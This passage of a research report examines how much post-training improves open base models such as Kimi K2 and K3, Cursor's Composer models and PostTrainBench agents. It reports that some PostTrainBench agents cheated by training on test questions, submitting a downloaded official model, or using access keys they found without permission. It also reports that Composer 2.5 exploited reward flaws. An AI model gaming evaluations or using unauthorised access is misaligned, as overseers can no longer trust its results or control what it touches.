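Moonshot's previous series also began with post-training and later added a lot of new text. Kimi K2, released in July 2025, has a trillion parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to The Decoder's *Kimi-K2 is the next open-weight AI milestone from China after Deepseek*. Moonshot updated it in September. Design for Online's *MoonshotAI* page republishes Artificial Analysis's scores for the July model, and the site has a similar page for the update.

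| Test | July 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic Index | 38.5 | 48.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 76.6% | 76.7% |
| MMLU-Pro | 82.4% | 81.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 7% | 6.3% |

Scores on the three question-answering tests hardly changed, while the score for agent tasks rose by 10 points. The 10-point rise is less reliable than the other figures because the pages do not date the Agentic Index. The September model could also read twice as much text at once, which may have required some extra training on long documents.

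In November 2025, Moonshot released K2 Thinking, its first K2 model trained to reason at length. Artificial Analysis (2025) noted that Moonshot's announcement referred only to post-training. The original K2 fixed 65.8% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, according to Moonshot. K2 Thinking fixed 71.3%, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records*. Moonshot also said the new model could make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row without human help. The 5.5-point gain is small compared with DeepSeek's on the AIME, perhaps because Moonshot had already trained K2 in tool use with reinforcement learning.

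K2.5 followed in January 2026. Moonshot built it by continuing to pretrain K2 on about 15 trillion tokens of text and images, according to Design for Online's page on the model. That was almost as much data as in the original pretraining. Any advantage that K2.5 or the later K2.6 and K2.7 Code have over the first K2 therefore can't be credited to post-training alone, even though the models share a name and K2.6 still has a trillion parameters.

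The same caution applies to DeepSeek's V4 and V4.1. Models with similar version numbers can have different bases, so V4.1 is evidence about post-training only if DeepSeek confirms that it built the model on V4's base.

### A new base, from K2.6 to K3

K3 replaced the K2 base with a new one that has nearly three times as many parameters and a different architecture. On its Kimi site, Moonshot says that these changes, along with better data and training methods, make K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning compute into capability. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested both K2.6 and K3 on version 4.1 of its index.

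| Measure | K2.6 | K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 44 | 57 |
| GDPval-AA v2, office work (Elo) | 1,190 | 1,668 |
| AA-Briefcase, long office projects (Elo) | 815 | 1,547 |
| Factual questions answered correctly | 33% | 46% |
| Hallucination rate | 39% | 51% |
| Tokens written during the tests | 166 million | 132 million |

Unlike the September update to K2, the new base brought a large gain in knowledge. K3 answered many more questions correctly than K2.6, and its wrong answers rose only slightly, from 26% to 28% of all questions. The hallucination rate counts wrong answers as a share of only the questions that the model didn't answer correctly. K2.6 failed to answer 67% of the questions correctly and gave a wrong answer to 39% of those, which is 26% of all questions. K3's hallucination rate is higher because it declined to answer less often when it didn't know the answer.

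This pattern fits the theoretical argument that reinforcement learning is better at making skills reliable than at supplying missing facts. But K3 had elaborate post-training as well as a better base than K2.6. *Kimi K3*, a set of third-party notes, describes how Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train nine specialist models and then distilled them into one. Some of the gain on office work probably came from this post-training.

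The 13 points that K3 gained over K2.6 and the 11 that K3.1 Pro gained over K3 don't show that post-training is worth nearly as much as a new base, because the two figures come from different versions of the index. Artificial Analysis changed both the tests and their weights between versions, which lowered K3's score from 57 to 44 although the model stayed the same.

Comparing scores across versions can even reverse the result. K3 scored 57 at launch and K3.1 Pro scored 55, so launch scores alone would suggest that more post-training had made the model worse. K2.6 had scored 54 in April on an older version, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), so K3 would appear to have gained only 3 points over it.

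### What else changed between releases

Even when two releases share a base, a higher score doesn't show which part of the later training helped. Moonshot reports "substantially larger post-training compute" but gives no figure, so the capability gained per additional GPU-hour can't be calculated. Moonshot also trained on new tasks and data. If it had used the same amount of compute on K3's original tasks, the gain might have been much smaller.

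Moonshot did separate the effect of cybersecurity data. It removed this material from both the training data and the reinforcement learning tasks before releasing K3.1 Pro's weights, because it did not want an open model to help attackers. In an internal test on recently discovered software flaws, reported by kv.by, K3 solved 33.3% of the problems, K3.1 Pro without the security data solved 81.0%, and the version with it 90.5%. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on other subjects, presumably because finding flaws depends on general skill at reading code and running programs.

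The test is probably very small, since all the published scores, including those of other companies' models, are multiples of one twenty-first. If there were 21 problems, K3 solved seven, K3.1 Pro trained without security data solved 17, and K3.1 Pro trained with it solved 19. The ten-problem gain from other training is large enough to take seriously, but the two-problem gain from security data could be due to chance.

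The harness can also change between releases. Moonshot used three different agent programs for K3's launch tests, depending on the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*. Franzen warns that Moonshot's comparisons of K3.1 Pro with closed models mix its own results with scores from elsewhere. Independent testing makes the comparison between K3 and K3.1 Pro fairer but doesn't fully solve the problem, because a developer may train the newer model to work well with a particular kind of harness.

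A first release may also leave easy improvements for the second. K3 launched with a single setting for reasoning effort, and Moonshot promised to add others later, which suggests that K3's post-training was unfinished. Some of K3.1 Pro's gains may therefore come from work that Moonshot could have done before July. Developers also usually don't release a model when an additional round of training brings no improvement, so published releases make another round look more effective than it is likely to be.

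Distillation matters most when judging how much post-training can add to a fixed base. Most of the exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot took place in the months before K3.1 Pro came out. If Moonshot trained K3.1 Pro on those exchanges, part of the improvement came from a stronger model that another company had pretrained. The improvement would still show how much a fixed base can learn, but not how much it could have learned without a stronger teacher. This objection applies less to the gains from V3 to R1, because R1-Zero had already achieved a similar AIME score from the same base without imitating a teacher during post-training.

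## What outside developers have built on open base models

DeepSeek and Moonshot had pretrained the base models they later improved, so they knew what text the models had learned from. Outside developers usually have only the weights, but several have still produced models that outperform the maker's own post-trained model on the tasks they trained for. The most ambitious attempt so far is by Cursor, a company that sells a code editor with built-in AI agents.

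### Cursor's Composer 2

In March 2026, Cursor released Composer 2, a software engineering model built on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. Cursor did not mention the base model at first, but users soon found out. Moonshot then congratulated Cursor and said that it used Kimi K2.5 under an authorised commercial partnership (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two phases of training. The first was continued pretraining on a large body of text, mostly code, followed by a short round of supervised fine-tuning on coding tasks. The second was reinforcement learning in copies of real Cursor sessions, where the model could edit files, run commands and search the code or the web. Rewards depended on whether the code was correct, concise and in line with good engineering practice. When a session grew too long, the model summarised it and continued from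 the summary. The final reward also applied to the summaries, so the model learned which details to keep.

Cursor removed the step in GRPO that divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half the attempts at a task earn 1 and the other half earn 0.99 because their code is slightly longer. Standard GRPO would give them advantages of 1 and −1, the same as if half had succeeded and half had failed. Without the division, the advantages are 0.005 and −0.005.

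The table compares Composer 2 with its starting point and with GPT-5.4, a leading closed model at the time.

| Test | Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's figure | Kimi K2.5, Cursor's harness | Composer 2, Cursor's harness | GPT-5.4, Cursor's harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | none | 36.0% | 61.3% | 63.9% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 73.0% | 65.1% | 73.7% | 76.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 50.8% | 47.3% | 61.7% | 66.5% |

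On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of bugs in several programming languages, Composer 2 scored 8.6 points higher than Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's harness but only 0.7 points higher than the score Moonshot had reported for Kimi. Cursor calls the two models similar on this test. The improvement on Terminal-Bench is more convincing, at 14.4 points in Cursor's harness and 10.9 over Moonshot's figure.

The 25-point gain on CursorBench is harder to interpret because part of it may come from familiarity with Cursor's tools. Cursor designed the test, the harness and the training tasks, and Composer 2, unlike Kimi K2.5, had been trained in that harness. This familiarity is useful to Cursor's customers but might not carry over to other software. The tasks in this private test do look more like ordinary work than those in public benchmarks, since Cursor took them from its own engineers' sessions. The median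 solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench, and the median request is only 390 characters long. In one task, an engineer complains that a program reports failure even though a retry succeeded, and the agent has to trace this to a bug in the software that converts the code.

Cursor also reports that reinforcement learning raised both the average score and the best-of-K score, which is the score of the best of K attempts. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, says this suggests that the model was learning new solution paths. The strength of this evidence depends on K. For example, if training raises the success rate on a task the model could already solve from 2% to 20%, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts rises from 15% to 83%. The result is still encouraging, because coverage fell in Yue and colleagues' longest run, which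 reused the same problems many times, whereas Cursor never used the same task twice.

Continued pretraining may account for a good deal of Composer 2's improvement, so the model doesn't show how much post-training alone can add. Cursor found on a smaller Qwen model that more continued pretraining led to higher rewards during later reinforcement learning. To separate the two effects, Cursor would have to run the same reinforcement learning on the original Kimi K2.5.

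### Composer 2.5 and Cursor's share of the compute

Cursor used the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint again for Composer 2.5, released in May 2026. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says that 85% of the model's compute goes into "additional training and RL". This figure evidently includes continued pretraining, so reinforcement learning alone received less than 85%. According to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026), Cursor's Lee Robinson had said that about a quarter of Composer 2's compute came from the base.

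If both figures count the base in the same way, Cursor used about three times the base's compute to train Composer 2, and 5.7 times the base's compute to train Composer 2.5. Cursor's own training compute therefore nearly doubled between the two versions. Starting from an open base saved Cursor only 15% of the total compute for Composer 2.5, though it also saved the work of designing and pretraining a large model.

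| Test | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 3.1 | 52.2% | 63.2% | 64.8% | 64.3% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 73.7% | 79.8% | 80.5% | 77.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 61.7% | 69.3% | 69.4% | 82.7% |

Composer 2 scores lower here because CursorBench 3.1 has harder tasks than the earlier version. The closed models' CursorBench scores are for their highest effort settings, and their other scores come from their own developers.

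Independent tests also put Composer 2.5, which was built on an open base, close to the best closed models at coding. On Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, it scored 63 in Cursor's harness, while Opus 4.7 scored 67 and GPT-5.5 scored 65 in their makers' harnesses, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. It cost $0.44 per task, compared with $4.14 for Opus 4.7 at maximum effort. The tests didn't measure how the extra training affected the model's abilities outside coding.

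Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2. In one kind of task, the model had to delete a feature from a program, clean up what was left, and make sure everything else still worked. Cursor also added a form of self-distillation. When the model tried to call a nonexistent tool, Cursor inserted a list of available tools at that point and trained the model towards the choices it made after seeing the list. The Indian Express also reports Cursor's warning that training on synthetic tasks led the model to exploit flaws in the rewards.

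Cursor has since turned to pretraining. SpaceX bought the company in 2026, and The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reports that Cursor's next model is not built on an open base and uses 10 to 20 times as much compute as its earlier models. Cursor's homepage, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, listed Grok under "Models" in November 2026. The change suggests that Cursor expected more from a new base than from more post-training on Kimi K2.5, but there were other reasons to switch. SpaceX could supply a very large computing cluster, and some customers may have disliked relying on a Chinese model.

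### Projects on older and smaller bases

Other companies have worked with smaller budgets or older base models. The table gives one result for each company, next to results for the base model maker's own post-trained model and a leading closed model of the time. The developers reported these scores themselves, often with different settings, so differences of a few points mean little.

| Outside model | Test | Outside model's score | Maker's own model | Closed model at the time |
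|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra, April 2025 | GPQA Diamond | 76% | Llama 3.1 405B Instruct, about 51% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 84% |
| DeepSWE, July 2025 | SWE-bench Verified | 42% | Qwen3-32B, 23% | Claude Sonnet 4, 73% |
| Hermes 4 405B, August 2025 | GPQA Diamond | 71% | Llama 3.1 405B Instruct, about 51% | GPT-5, 86% |
| INTELLECT-3, November 2025 | AIME 2025 | 88% | GLM-4.5-Air, 82% | Gemini 3 Pro, 95% |

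All four outside models beat the original developer's own post-trained version, but none matched the best closed model. The two Llama projects had the easiest version to beat, because Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, before developers commonly trained models to reason at length. Their gains of 20 to 25 points therefore show how much a newer kind of post-training can add to an older base, not that NVIDIA and Nous Research were better than Meta at the same kind of post-training.

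NVIDIA changed its base more than the others did. It cut Meta's finished assistant from 405 billion parameters to 253 billion to make it cheaper to run, then restored its performance with about 150 billion tokens of distillation and continued pretraining. NVIDIA then used supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces, with DeepSeek's R1 as the main source, and reinforcement learning on science questions. The finished model scored higher than R1 on GPQA Diamond.

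Nous Research instead trained Hermes 4 from the raw Llama base, using only supervised fine-tuning on about 19 billion tokens of mostly synthetic examples. Hermes 4 did worse than NVIDIA's model on GPQA Diamond but better on the 2025 AIME, where it scored 78% against 72.5%. The two teams thus reached similar levels from the same family of weights, using quite different methods.

INTELLECT-3 is the fairest test of whether outsiders can match a base model's maker. Only four months before its release, Zhipu had released GLM-4.5-Air, which it had trained to reason and use tools. Prime Intellect started from the same base model and applied supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding, science and agent tasks. INTELLECT-3 scored six points higher than GLM-4.5-Air on the 2025 AIME and about eight points higher on LiveCodeBench, but only one point higher on GPQA Diamond.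 This resembles the Kimi releases, where scores on factual questions hardly moved.

The Agentica team and Together AI built DeepSWE by training Alibaba's Qwen3-32B with reinforcement learning alone, on about 4,500 software tasks built from public code. Alibaba had already post-trained the model, so DeepSWE's 19-point gain came on top of that training. Using a selection program to choose among 16 attempts per bug raised the score from 42% to 59%, still well below Claude Sonnet 4's result with one attempt.

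### Hobbyist fine-tunes and merges

Hobbyists have released thousands of modified open models, many of them made by merging existing ones. To merge two models that share a base, a developer combines their weights, in the simplest case by averaging each pair of corresponding weights. Merging requires no training and can run on an ordinary computer. Fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, so the average of two fine-tuned versions usually still works and may keep skills from both.

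Merging models can produce substantial gains. In 2024, the Japanese company Sakana AI used an automatic search to combine a Japanese language model with two English mathematics models, all based on Mistral 7B. The three models scored 10%, 18% and 30% on mathematics problems in Japanese, and the merged model scored 52%. None of the original models had both the Japanese and the mathematical skills the test required. Merging resembles distilling several specialist models into one, but it requires almost no computation.

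Success on the Open LLM Leaderboard is weaker evidence. Hugging Face, which hosts most open models, ran this public ranking from 2023 to 2025. In early 2024, community fine-tunes and merges held many of the top places. Anyone could submit new versions of a model and see their scores, so developers could keep whichever one happened to do best on the test questions. A merge could also inherit memorised answers from any of its component models, often without its creator knowing.

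Hugging Face replaced the leaderboard's tests in June 2024 because scores had bunched near the top and some models showed signs of having been trained on the questions. Alibaba's official Qwen2-72B-Instruct led the new ranking at its launch. Community models had therefore lost much of their earlier lead over official releases, although the new ranking also included newer official models.

Community models later returned to the top of the leaderboard. David Noel Ng made one of them, RYS-XLarge, by repeating seven of the middle layers of a fine-tuned Qwen2 model without changing any weights. Doing some of the processing twice seems to have improved the model. Such tricks can raise a strong model's score by a few points for little money, but hobbyists have not shown gains comparable to those from teaching a model to reason at length.

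### PostTrainBench: AI agents as outside developers

An outside developer might also have an AI agent do the post-training. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a small base model, a target test, internet access and ten hours on one Nvidia H100 processor. The agent receives no training data or starter code, so it has to find or create examples, choose a method, run the training and submit the finished weights. It is not allowed to train on the test questions or submit a different model.

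An agent trains each of four base models, which have 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, for each of seven tests, making 28 models in all. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Google's Gemma-3-4B at writing Python functions. The base model scored zero in the agent's initial check. The agent's first training attempt, on 203,000 examples, ran out of time after nearly six hours. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples and reached 28.7%, and used the remaining time to train on 30,000 and reached 37.3%. The agent's own model calls cost $4.62.

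The overall score is a weighted average, with the weight of each test proportional to

1 / (official model's score − base model's score)

Raising the base models to the official models' level on any one test therefore adds about 6.2 points to the total, however large the gap was. The official models are the versions the makers themselves trained to follow instructions.

| Models tested | Weighted average |
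|---|---|
| Base models, question alone | 7.5% |
| Base models with solved examples in the prompt | 18.1% |
| Trained by Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent | 23.2% |
| Official instruction-tuned models | 51.1% |

The best agent closed 36% of the gap between the base and official models, but about 60% of that gain came from two tests, function calling and multiple-choice science questions. On function calling, where a model must write a correctly formatted request to a tool, the average score rose from 1.5% to 75.9%. On the science questions it rose from 8.5% to 25.5%, roughly the level of random guessing. Both gains probably came mostly from learning the required format. Putting solved examples in the prompt, without any training, produced an overall gain two-thirds as large as the agent's, and did better than the agent's trained models on both grade-school mathematics and programming.

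In a few cases, agents beat the official models. GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version. An agent also beat the official SmolLM3-3B on the same test, 91% to 84%. Rank and colleagues point out that the agents trained each model for a single test, while the makers needed one model that could do many things. In a third case, an agent-trained Gemma model scored 33% on the science questions and Google's scored 31%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

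Some agents cheated by training on test questions, downloading the official model instead of training their own, or using access keys they had found to generate data without permission. Another model checks for the first two kinds of cheating, and any run it flags receives the base model's score.

Agents have improved quickly. The ICML version of *PostTrainBench* reports a score of 27.9% for the best agent. In November 2026, *TrainExplorer* reported results for newer agents on one of the benchmark's base models, Qwen3-4B-Base.

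| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Official model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 15.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 75.0% | 51.5% | 82.2% |
| Programming | 56.1% | 29.0% | 70.1% |
| Function calling | 93.5% | 47.0% | 84.0% |
| Science questions | 30.5% | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| Health advice | 27.5% | 32.6% | 29.6% |
| Creative writing | 13.6% | 37.2% | 49.2% |
| Weighted average | 36.5% | 30.8% | 44.8% |

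The base model's average was 4.5%, so GPT-5.6 Sol closed 79% of the gap. That figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 36%, which covered four base models, but it is still a large share for ten hours on one processor. The remaining gap is mostly in writing, programming and competition mathematics.

However, this benchmark seems to understate what Alibaba's post-training can do in mathematics, perhaps because of its prompt or response limits. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* reports that Qwen3-4B scores 65.6% on the 2025 AIME when it reasons at length, more than twice the official model's score on this benchmark. An agent could match the official score here and still be far behind Alibaba.

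Better scaffolds may help the agents. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored about 20% in OpenAI's harness but 7.7% in OpenCode, barely above the base models. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several projects that add structure to the agent's work. One of these, DataMaster, keeps a branching record of the datasets an agent has tried and reuses what it learned from them. RSI-Dojo itself generates post-training tasks for an agent to practise on, to train the skill into the model's weights.

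### Budgets and missing resources

The projects differ greatly in scale. The table gives approximate GPU-hours, which are not strictly comparable because the projects used different GPUs. The DeepSWE and INTELLECT-3 figures are the number of GPUs times the reported duration, and the INTELLECT-3 figure assumes that all of them ran for the full two months.

| Project | Training covered | GPU-hours |
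|---|---|---|
| PostTrainBench | One small model for one test | 10 |
| DeepSWE | Reinforcement learning | 9,200 |
| Hermes 4 405B | Supervised fine-tuning | 72,000 |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | Reinforcement learning only | 140,000 |
| INTELLECT-3 | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 740,000 |
| Composer 2 | Continued pretraining and reinforcement learning | perhaps 13 million |

The Composer 2 figure is a rough estimate from Robinson's statement. Moonshot pretrained Kimi K2.5 and its predecessor on about 30 trillion tokens in all, with 32 billion parameters active for each token. At the efficiency assumed earlier for Qwen2.5, that would take about 4.2 million GPU-hours. Cursor says it spent about three times as much compute as went into the base model, which would be about 13 million GPU-hours, though the actual number was probably lower because Cursor used newer processors. At $2 per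 hour, 13 million GPU-hours would cost about $25 million, which a company with billions in revenue can afford but a hobbyist or most universities cannot.

Compute alone would not be enough, because the model also needs environments to practise in. Cursor can run hundreds of thousands of isolated coding environments at once, each with its own files, tools and, if needed, a browser. These closely copy the product that customers use. Moonshot trained K3.1 Pro on hundreds of kinds of tasks, whereas DeepSWE had 4,500 tasks of a single kind. Outside groups could share the work of building environments, and Prime Intellect encourages this through a public collection. Models may also reduce that work, since Cursor uses earlier versions of Composer to set up and check new environments automatically.

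User data is harder to share. Cursor serves new versions of Composer to customers and uses their responses as rewards, sometimes releasing an improved version several times a day. A group without a popular product has no comparable data, and privacy rules may prevent companies from publishing theirs. Public tasks can partly replace this data when success is easy to check, as in fixing a failing program, but they work less well when customers disagree about what a good answer is.

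Teacher models are the easiest resource for outside developers to obtain until their own model matches the best open one. After that, progress depends much more on their own training environments and users, which makes the work harder for small groups just as they approach the frontier.

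## How gains depend on compute, base quality and kind of ability

Cursor nearly doubled its own training compute between Composer 2 and Composer 2.5, and the newer model scored higher. Another doubling might help much less. The gain depends on how much training the model has already had, how good the base model is, and what the developer wants the model to learn.

### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how scores rise with reinforcement learning compute. They mostly used an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from written reasoning traces. They trained it on about 52,000 mathematics problems and regularly tested it on 1,000 others from the same collection. Its success rate R followed an S-shaped curve:

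R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the compute spent so far, R₀ is the starting score, and A is the ceiling that the score approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B determines how steeply the curve climbs around that point.

For the standard version of their final recipe, ScaleRL, the ceiling was 61%, C_mid was 2,542 GPU-hours and B was 1.92. After 1,500 GPU-hours, the model had therefore made

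1 / (1 + (2,542 / 1,500)^1.92) = 27%

of its possible gain. Ten times as much compute brings it to 97%. Another tenfold increase, to 150,000 GPU-hours, adds only the last 3%. If the model had started at 30%, its score would have been 38%, then 60%, then 61%. From there, more of the same training would achieve almost nothing, although the model would still fail 39% of the time.

Khatri and colleagues also fitted the curve to the first half of their longest run, which took 100,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted the second half. A power law, the usual formula for pretraining, did much worse. Fitted to the same half, it predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem, but the actual score levelled off near 65%.

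### What raises the ceiling and what only saves time

The table gives fitted values for several versions of ScaleRL. The last two columns are calculated from the formula. Only the run with batches of 2,048 attempts actually lasted 100,000 GPU-hours.

| Version | C_mid, GPU-hours | Ceiling | Share of gain by 10,000 GPU-hours | Share of gain by 100,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (batches of 768 attempts, 14,000-token responses) | 2,542 | 61.0% | 93% | 99.9% |
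| Batches of 512 | 2,818 | 60.5% | 90% | 99.8% |
| Batches of 2,048 | 10,909 | 64.5% | 46% | 98% |
| 32,000-token responses | 11,272 | 64.5% | 44% | 98% |
| Larger model, Llama 4 Scout | 4,242 | 71.0% | 80% | 99.5% |

Larger batches and longer responses slowed training at first but raised the performance ceiling by 3.5 points. A developer who compared versions after a few thousand GPU-hours could easily pick the one with the lower ceiling. Using a larger model made the most difference, surpassing the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

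Some technical choices also appeared to change the ceiling. Doing the last layer's arithmetic at higher precision raised it from 52% to 61%, because this reduced the same mismatch between programs that made Tang and colleagues' runs collapse. Replacing DAPO's update rule with CISPO also helped. DAPO ignores a token once its probability has moved too far in the favoured direction, whereas CISPO limits the token's weight but still uses it in the update.

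These choices mattered much less once the rest of the recipe was good. Khatri and colleagues undid one choice at a time in the complete ScaleRL recipe, running each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. All the ceilings were within about two points of each other, the margin of error they had estimated from three repeated runs. Most of the choices, including how to average the updates, scale the advantages and stop overlong responses, affected only speed. For example, going back to DAPO's rule reduced B from 2.01 to 1.77.

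This is probably because several of the choices prevent the same kind of instability, so any one of them is unnecessary when the others are in place. A low ceiling may therefore come from a fault in the training software, and a plateau in one group's run is weak evidence that the base model cannot improve further. The changes that still raised the ceiling under a good recipe were larger batches, longer responses and a larger model, and only the larger model requires a different base.

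### Newer fits

Other researchers have found that the ceiling is hard to predict. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the S-curve with a simpler formula that has no ceiling, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. They fitted both to the first 200 steps of training on Qwen3-14B-Base, then continued training to step 350, by which point it had used nearly twice as much compute.

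The S-curve and the formula without a ceiling were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. After that, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the formula without a ceiling, while one trained on mathematics and coding levelled off, as the S-curve predicted. Both formulas predicted mathematics scores well but were less reliable for coding and planning.

Cheng and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that both formulas approximate the same process, in which training gradually moves probability towards strategies that work. Any short stretch of an S-curve looks straight when compute is on a logarithmic scale. Steady gains so far are therefore a reasonable basis for planning one more doubling of compute, but not a hundredfold increase.

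### Ord's case that reinforcement learning scales badly

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, argued in October 2025 that the gains reinforcement learning could deliver with little compute were nearly exhausted. He started from two charts OpenAI published for its reasoning model o1. One shows the AIME score rising with training compute, and the other with inference compute, the compute used to answer. OpenAI left the numbers off both compute axes, but Ord reads each as covering about a hundredfold increase.

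On his reading, 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Going from 20% to 80% by reinforcement learning would therefore take twice as many tenfold increases, or 10,000 times the compute. A later chart for o3, o1's successor, supports this estimate, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

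Ord compares this with pretraining, where each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. He cites estimates that matching one such step with inference alone takes about 1,000 times as much compute per answer. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, matching one GPT generation would take a million times as much reinforcement learning compute.

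Developers could afford the early increases in reinforcement learning because they started from almost nothing. If reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total training cost by about 9%. Once it costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. xAI suggested that it had reached this point with Grok 4 in July 2025. In the preprint *How well does reinforcement learning scale?*, Ord concludes that most further gains will have to come from longer reasoning, which users pay for with every answer.

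DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero used 3.75% as much compute as pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues. Ten times as much reinforcement learning would have raised DeepSeek's total compute by about a third. Outside developers spend no compute on pretraining the base model, so the same increase would multiply their total by ten, even if their first run was small.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees that, for tasks a model can already solve by thinking longer, more inference often seems more efficient than more reinforcement learning. But it notes that the data are limited and that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. Reinforcement learning can also let models solve tasks that no amount of inference compute could solve before. The paper disputes how long the cost burden on users will last, because the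 price of a given level of capability falls quickly.

Ord's estimate works out at about 15 points on the AIME for each tenfold increase in compute. In the worked example, which assumes a starting score of 30%, the first tenfold increase added 22 points and the second added one. The ScaleRL results therefore suggest that adding compute to a fixed recipe can yield less than Ord's estimate, but that larger batches and longer responses can make room for more progress. OpenAI probably also changed its methods between o1 and o3, so its charts may not show the effect of compute alone.

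Longer responses may explain some of the inefficiency. If average response length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so a hundred times as much compute allows only ten times as many steps.

The million-fold figure is the weakest part of the argument, because it is the product of several rough estimates and relies on points on a mathematics exam as a measure of general ability. The point about cost is much stronger, since it depends only on the assumption that each tenfold increase brings a limited gain.

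### Larger and better-trained bases

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters on more than 50,000 mathematics problems. If L is the share of test problems a model fails, C is the compute and N is the model's size, their results follow

log L = −k(N)·log C + E(N), with k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

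E(N) is a constant for each model size, and k is the rate of learning. If k were 0.1, ten times as much compute would cut the failures by 21%. The rate rises with model size towards a limit, K_max, and equals half that limit when the model has N₀ parameters. Larger models learned faster, but the gain in speed from added size shrank beyond 32 billion parameters. With the same compute, the 32-billion-parameter model was ahead of the 72-billion one at first because it could take more training steps.

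The formula also fitted Llama 3 models, although they scored lower. The 70-billion-parameter Llama peaked at about 50% on the test problems, compared with about 59% for the largest Qwen model. However, the formula has no ceiling, and ScaleRL's longer runs suggest that it would eventually overestimate performance.

Models of the same size also respond differently to post-training depending on how much pretraining they had. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with chess, which allowed them to pretrain many small models and check every move. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning written as sequences of moves, and then trained them on puzzles with reinforcement learning. A model received a reward only if every move in its solution was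 correct.

Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, lower pretraining loss, which means better prediction of human moves, was closely associated with a higher puzzle score after the same amount of reinforcement learning. The rank correlation between loss and score was −0.93 at the lowest compute level and −0.99 at the highest. Pretraining on more games gave models a better starting point and also made them improve faster during reinforcement learning.

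Reinforcement learning improved pass@16 only a little in the larger chess models, and more pretraining often improved it more. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised the probability of correct moves that had been very unlikely, but it also made wrong moves more likely.

A smaller experiment with language gave similar results. Shen and colleagues pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model, mostly on mathematical text, and saved 14 checkpoints between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. Later checkpoints improved faster during reinforcement learning and scored higher after it.

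Cursor's experiment on Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B is closer to an outside developer's situation because it started from an existing model. Cursor gave the model three different amounts of continued pretraining on code, then applied the same short fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to each version. The better a version predicted the code in Cursor's own codebase before reinforcement learning, the higher its reward afterwards. With only three versions, this ordering would occur by chance one time in six if prediction and reward were unrelated. The same pattern appeared in the chess and mathematics experiments, which makes the result more convincing.

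*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes work by Kang and colleagues in which checkpoints that scored higher after supervised fine-tuning sometimes did worse after reinforcement learning. Loss on unseen text and pass@k at large k predicted the final results better than those scores did. Supervised fine-tuning may make a model more accurate while removing some of the variety that reinforcement learning needs.

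For the chess models, Shen and colleagues estimate that when compute is split between pretraining and reinforcement learning, the best share for reinforcement learning rises with the total budget, from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for a 680-million-parameter one. Cursor's own training, done after Moonshot's, accounted for 85% of Composer 2.5's compute, though part of it was continued pretraining. That split can make sense for a company that gets the base model for free, even if using more of the total compute to build a better base would have been more efficient. The chess models are far too small to show what split would be best for a model like Kimi K2.5.

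### Which abilities improve

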